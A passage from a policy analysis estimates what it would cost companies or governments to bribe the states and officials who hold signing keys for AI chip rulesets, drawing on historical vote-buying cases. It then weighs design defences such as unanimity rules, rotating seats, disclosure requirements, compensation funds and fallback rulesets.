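The alleged bribes for officials over the 2018 World Cup were $1 million and $5 million, or about $1.5 million and $7.5 million in today's money. The average price of the three votes for South Africa was within that range, at about $5 million in today's money.

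Multiplying each price by the number of holders needed gives these illustrative totals:

| Body | Price per holder | Changing the rules | Blocking a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, outside buyer | $23–96 million a year for a smaller state | $90–380 million a year, plus the price of one great power | $70–290 million a year |
| Seven states, one of the great powers buying | $23–96 million a year for a smaller state | $90–380 million a year | $50–190 million a year |
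| Fifteen states, Security Council prices | $23–96 million a year | $210–860 million a year | $160–670 million a year |
| Fifteen states, whaling prices | $2.5 million a year | $23 million a year | $18 million a year |
| Seven officials | $1.5–7.5 million, paid once | $7.5–38 million | $4.5–23 million |

The body with seven states requires five signatures. A great power that holds a key already has one, and at Security Council prices it could buy the other four from the smaller states out of an ordinary aid budget. An outsider would have to win over a great power as well as the four smaller states, and none of the past cases shows what that would cost.

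An AI company might do the same by persuading its own government to sign. *The Closing Window* argues that the leaders of these companies were selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI and probably expect enormous personal rewards from it. If the company got one great power's signature by lobbying, it would have to pay for only the other four.

Officials are by far the cheapest to bribe, but governments would quickly notice a new ruleset that they had not approved. A bribed official is more useful for less visible acts, such as secretly extending the old rules for hidden chips, or for decisions that governments have left to him. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can exempt some training runs from the limit if its director-general considers them safe and neither council member objects. A company could bribe the director-general to approve a dangerous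 project as medical research, much as Ng Lap Seng paid two diplomats to make his conference centre appear to have UN backing.

### The prices beside the stakes

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money is going to AI, according to IBTimes' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The midpoint, $730 billion, is about $2 billion a day. The highest total for the fifteen states, $860 million for a year of control, equals about ten hours of that spending, and the highest total for the officials equals less than half an hour.

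A buyer gains only what a change in the rules is worth to it, and capital spending does not measure the value of controlling the chips. Even so, the buyer's gain could easily exceed the price of the bribes. If a strict ruleset left 1 percent of one year's new equipment idle, the four companies would waste $7.3 billion, including $1.4 billion at Meta, which plans to spend about $140 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because of delayed deliveries, which is more than any total in the table that does not include a great power.

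Large companies and rich governments could therefore afford these bribes. A holder's refusal to sell, or the fear of exposure and retaliation, could still stop them.

### The assumption that matters most

Suppose each of the fifteen states wants $60 million a year, the middle of the Security Council range. Nine signatures then cost $540 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

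| Change | Total | Multiple of $540 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each state accepts the whaling price | $23 million | 0.04 |
| Each state wants $23 million | $210 million | 0.4 |
| The rule requires 11 signatures | $660 million | 1.2 |
| Each state wants $96 million | $860 million | 1.6 |
| The buyer needs control for ten years | $5.4 billion | 10 |
| The sellers share a tenth of a $73 billion gain | $7.3 billion | 14 |
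| One signature must come from a great power that wants $73 billion | $73 billion | 136 |

The $73 billion is only a placeholder, equal to a tenth of the four companies' capital spending. But needing the consent of a great power that is not already on the buyer's side would still matter more than any other change in the table if that power wanted more than about $7 billion. Requiring two more signatures from small states raises the price by only 22 percent.

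### Whether past prices apply

A Security Council member that takes American aid can still vote against the United States on a question it cares about. A buyer that wanted lasting control of the chips would need holders to sign whatever it drafted, including rules that hurt them, so past prices probably underestimate what it would have to pay. But those prices cover a whole year of votes, about 36 on average, and a buyer might need each holder's signature only once, if an update could lower the number of signatures required for later updates.

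Sellers also get more when the stakes rise. US aid to Council members rose most in busy years. Key holders could see from company accounts how much money depended on their decision, and demand a share. Competition among sellers would limit this in the body of fifteen, where the buyer needs only nine states and one that asks for $1 billion may lose the sale to another. A great power buying signatures in the body of seven needs all four smaller states unless a rival great power signs. Each of the four could hold out for a large part of the gain, so the true price may be far above $380 million.

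Great powers may refuse to sell at any price. Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race between two states helps to show when. Each state gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to an agreement. If they race instead, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0, but there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Now suppose one state wants to buy the other's signature for a ruleset that would guarantee it victory, with the same risk of catastrophe. The buyer's expected payoff is

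$$0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$$

The buyer gains 0.35 and the seller loses 1, so no payment can leave both better off if money is worth the same to both. A sale is possible only if winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable, but note that a state that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally might put the figure anywhere from 2 to 10.

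This argument applies only to decisions that could settle the race. On a smaller matter, a great power may sell its signature cheaply or trade it for a favour. In 1990, China reportedly got a blocked World Bank loan after it chose not to veto the use of force against Iraq, a choice that did little harm to its interests.

A rival bidder could raise the price much further. If another government would spend up to $10 billion to protect the existing rules, Groseclose and Snyder's formula implies that the first buyer would have to pay the fifteen states about $21 billion, roughly 40 times the $540 million estimate. But a rival can respond only to offers it knows about, and most past cases had a single active buyer, so governments that want to protect the rules should not count on outbidding a secret bribe.

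Rulesets that expire after three months would force the buyer to obtain new signatures four times a year. One annual payment could cover all four signings, so the price would not necessarily quadruple, but the bribery would be harder to keep secret. If each of nine bribed holders had a 1 percent chance of being exposed at each signing, the chance that at least one would be exposed would be 30 percent over one year and 97 percent over ten.

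This protection disappears under an alternative that Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, in which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners could ignore updates, so they would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would keep them safe from abusive new restrictions, but a buyer who bribed the holders to loosen the rules once would never have to pay again, because nobody could force owners to accept tighter rules afterwards.

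Finally, control of the keys is worth less if excluded states can build other chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China restrained themselves without enforcing the same limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. At $540 million a year, the buyer would pay about $1.1 billion for two years. It would have no reason to pay for ten years, but a two-year lead in AI could still be worth far more than that.

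Most of these objections suggest that the totals are too low, but not that bribery would be unaffordable, except where a great power has to consent. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the design of the body.

### Unanimity

Suppose each smaller state in the body of seven wants $60 million a year and each great power wants a much larger sum, $G$.

| Signatures required | Outsider changes the rules | Great power with a key changes the rules | Outsider blocks a change |
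|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $240 million | $180 million | $240 million |
| 5 | $240 million + $G$ | $240 million | $180 million |
| 6 | $240 million + $2G$ | $240 million + $G$ | $120 million |
| 7 | $240 million + $3G$ | $240 million + $2G$ | $60 million |

Unanimity makes control extremely expensive, and perhaps impossible, to buy. But it also lets an outsider block any change by paying one small state $60 million a year, and a key holder that dislikes a change can block it without being paid. The Whaling Commission's three-quarters rule had both effects. Japan spent decades supporting its allies and never came close to lifting the moratorium, yet those allies could still help block a new whale sanctuary after Japan had left.

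If only the three great powers held keys and all three had to sign, an outsider would have to pay $G$ to block a change. But each great power could still veto a change for free, and smaller states would have no say in rules that restrict their chips.

One compromise would be to follow the Montreal Protocol's fund, whose decisions need a majority of both developing and richer countries. A new ruleset could require signatures from two of the three great powers and three of the four smaller states. Changing the rules would then cost an outsider $180 million + $2G$ and a great power $180 million + $G$. This would protect the rules almost as well as a 6-of-7 rule, but the body could still act with one great power and one smaller state missing. Blocking would cost $120 million, the same as under a 6-of-7 rule.

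### Terms and membership

Rotating seats make bribery somewhat more expensive. US aid to Security Council members rose in the year of their election as well as during their two-year terms, so a buyer might pay for three years to get two years of votes, raising the cost by half. Permanent holders give a buyer time to build a lasting relationship. Dominica, for example, voted with Japan every time from 1997 to 2006. But permanent holders also have more time to learn to trust one another and to punish any member that sells its signature.

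Rotation also creates a technical problem. Chips would have to accept each new holder's key and reject the old one. A hidden chip that had not received the update would still accept the old keys, so a former holder could keep selling signatures for it. The case for long terms is therefore stronger for key holders than for members of an ordinary committee.

Fixed terms help only if someone can remove a corrupt official. Scher and colleagues propose a four-year term for the director-general, renewable once, and would let the council recall him early. But the council acts by consensus, so a recall would presumably need both the United States and China to agree, and someone who had bribed either government could keep him in office.

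Closing the membership would prevent a buyer from bringing in friendly voters, as both sides did in the Whaling Commission. But excluded states would have less reason to respect the rules and more reason to make their own chips. A closed body is also hard to reform. The IAEA's members agreed to enlarge its Board in 1999, but the change had not taken effect by 2026.

Letting a bloc of small states share one key, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would give more countries a stake, but it could also make that key's signature cheap to buy. If eleven small islands decided by majority how to use their key, a buyer would need to bribe six of them. At whaling prices, that would cost $15 million a year, a quarter of what a single state wants in the example above. The bloc could require nine votes instead, but then three islands could stop it from signing.

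### Secrecy and disclosure

A threshold signature could hide which holders had signed, but the World Cup votes suggest that this would do little to prevent bribery. Jack Warner voted by secret ballot and still received South Africa's money after it won the right to host. Hiding the signers would also make it harder to find out who had secretly extended an old ruleset.

Concealing votes may be more useful against threats than against bribes. In the shipping vote of 2025, the United States could see how each country voted and could have punished those that defied it. If it had known only the result, it would have had to threaten every country or none. So the choice depends on whether bribes or threats are the greater danger. Threats may well be the greater danger in a body that includes small states dependent on a great power.

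Requiring states to disclose payments to key holders would cost little, but it would not stop payments that a government is willing to defend. Japan published figures for its fisheries aid in 2006 and continued to deny that it was buying votes.

Disclosure should work better against bribes to officials, which depend on secrecy. The rules would have to cover relatives and associated companies, since Ng paid John Ashe's wife as a consultant and sent money to a company linked to Francis Lorenzo's brother. The UN's reform after that scandal applied only to Presidents of the General Assembly. A wider rule would intrude on more people's privacy, and some honest candidates might decline the job.

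### What sellers stand to lose

A fund could openly compensate smaller key holders for obeying the rules, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for poor countries, and stop paying any holder that sold its signature. Paying fifteen states $60 million each would cost $900 million a year, about 0.12 percent of the four companies' capital spending. If a state expected ten more years of payments and a 25 percent chance of being caught, selling would cost it an expected $150 million. A state that would otherwise have sold for $60 million would then want $210 million.

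Payments to key holders must not depend on their signing a particular ruleset, or the fund would itself be buying votes. The fund would also need reliable money. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed on funding of little more than half the lowest estimate of what their fund needed for 2027–2029. A shortfall that large would give key holders a reason to look for other income.

Penalties for officials work in much the same way. An official who wants $100,000 to risk a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million would want $500,000 if the loss rose to $10 million or the chance rose to 25 percent. FIFA's experience suggests concentrating on detection, because Warner took South Africa's money after a new code banned bribes. Better detection requires investigators who can follow money across borders, and a government could misuse such investigations to remove an honest official from a rival state. Investigators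 may also have to offer leniency to witnesses such as Lorenzo, which weakens the penalty.

Requiring three officials to use each key would make secret bribery harder. A buyer that needed five keys would have to bribe 15 officials, for a total of $23 million to $113 million. If each official had a 5 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance of exposure would be 54 percent, up from 23 percent with five officials. But any one of a state's three officials could then hold up its signature.

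A fallback ruleset makes a successful bribe less valuable. If chips could still do four-fifths of their work after a ruleset expired, a group that blocked every update and extension would endanger about $146 billion of the four companies' yearly investment instead of $730 billion. Japan's withdrawal from the Whaling Commission is the closest parallel. Once Japan decided to hunt in its own waters without the Commission's approval, it had much less reason to pay for votes there.

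A fallback does not reduce the value of a bribe to loosen the rules, and it could give buyers something new to pay for. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might permanently allow certain computations once particular authorities approved them. A buyer who bribed the authorities for one such approval would benefit for as long as the chips lasted. Better algorithms could also make once-harmless computations dangerous. The fallback therefore has to be narrow enough to stay safe, but the narrower it is, the more a group could extort by threatening to let the ruleset expire.
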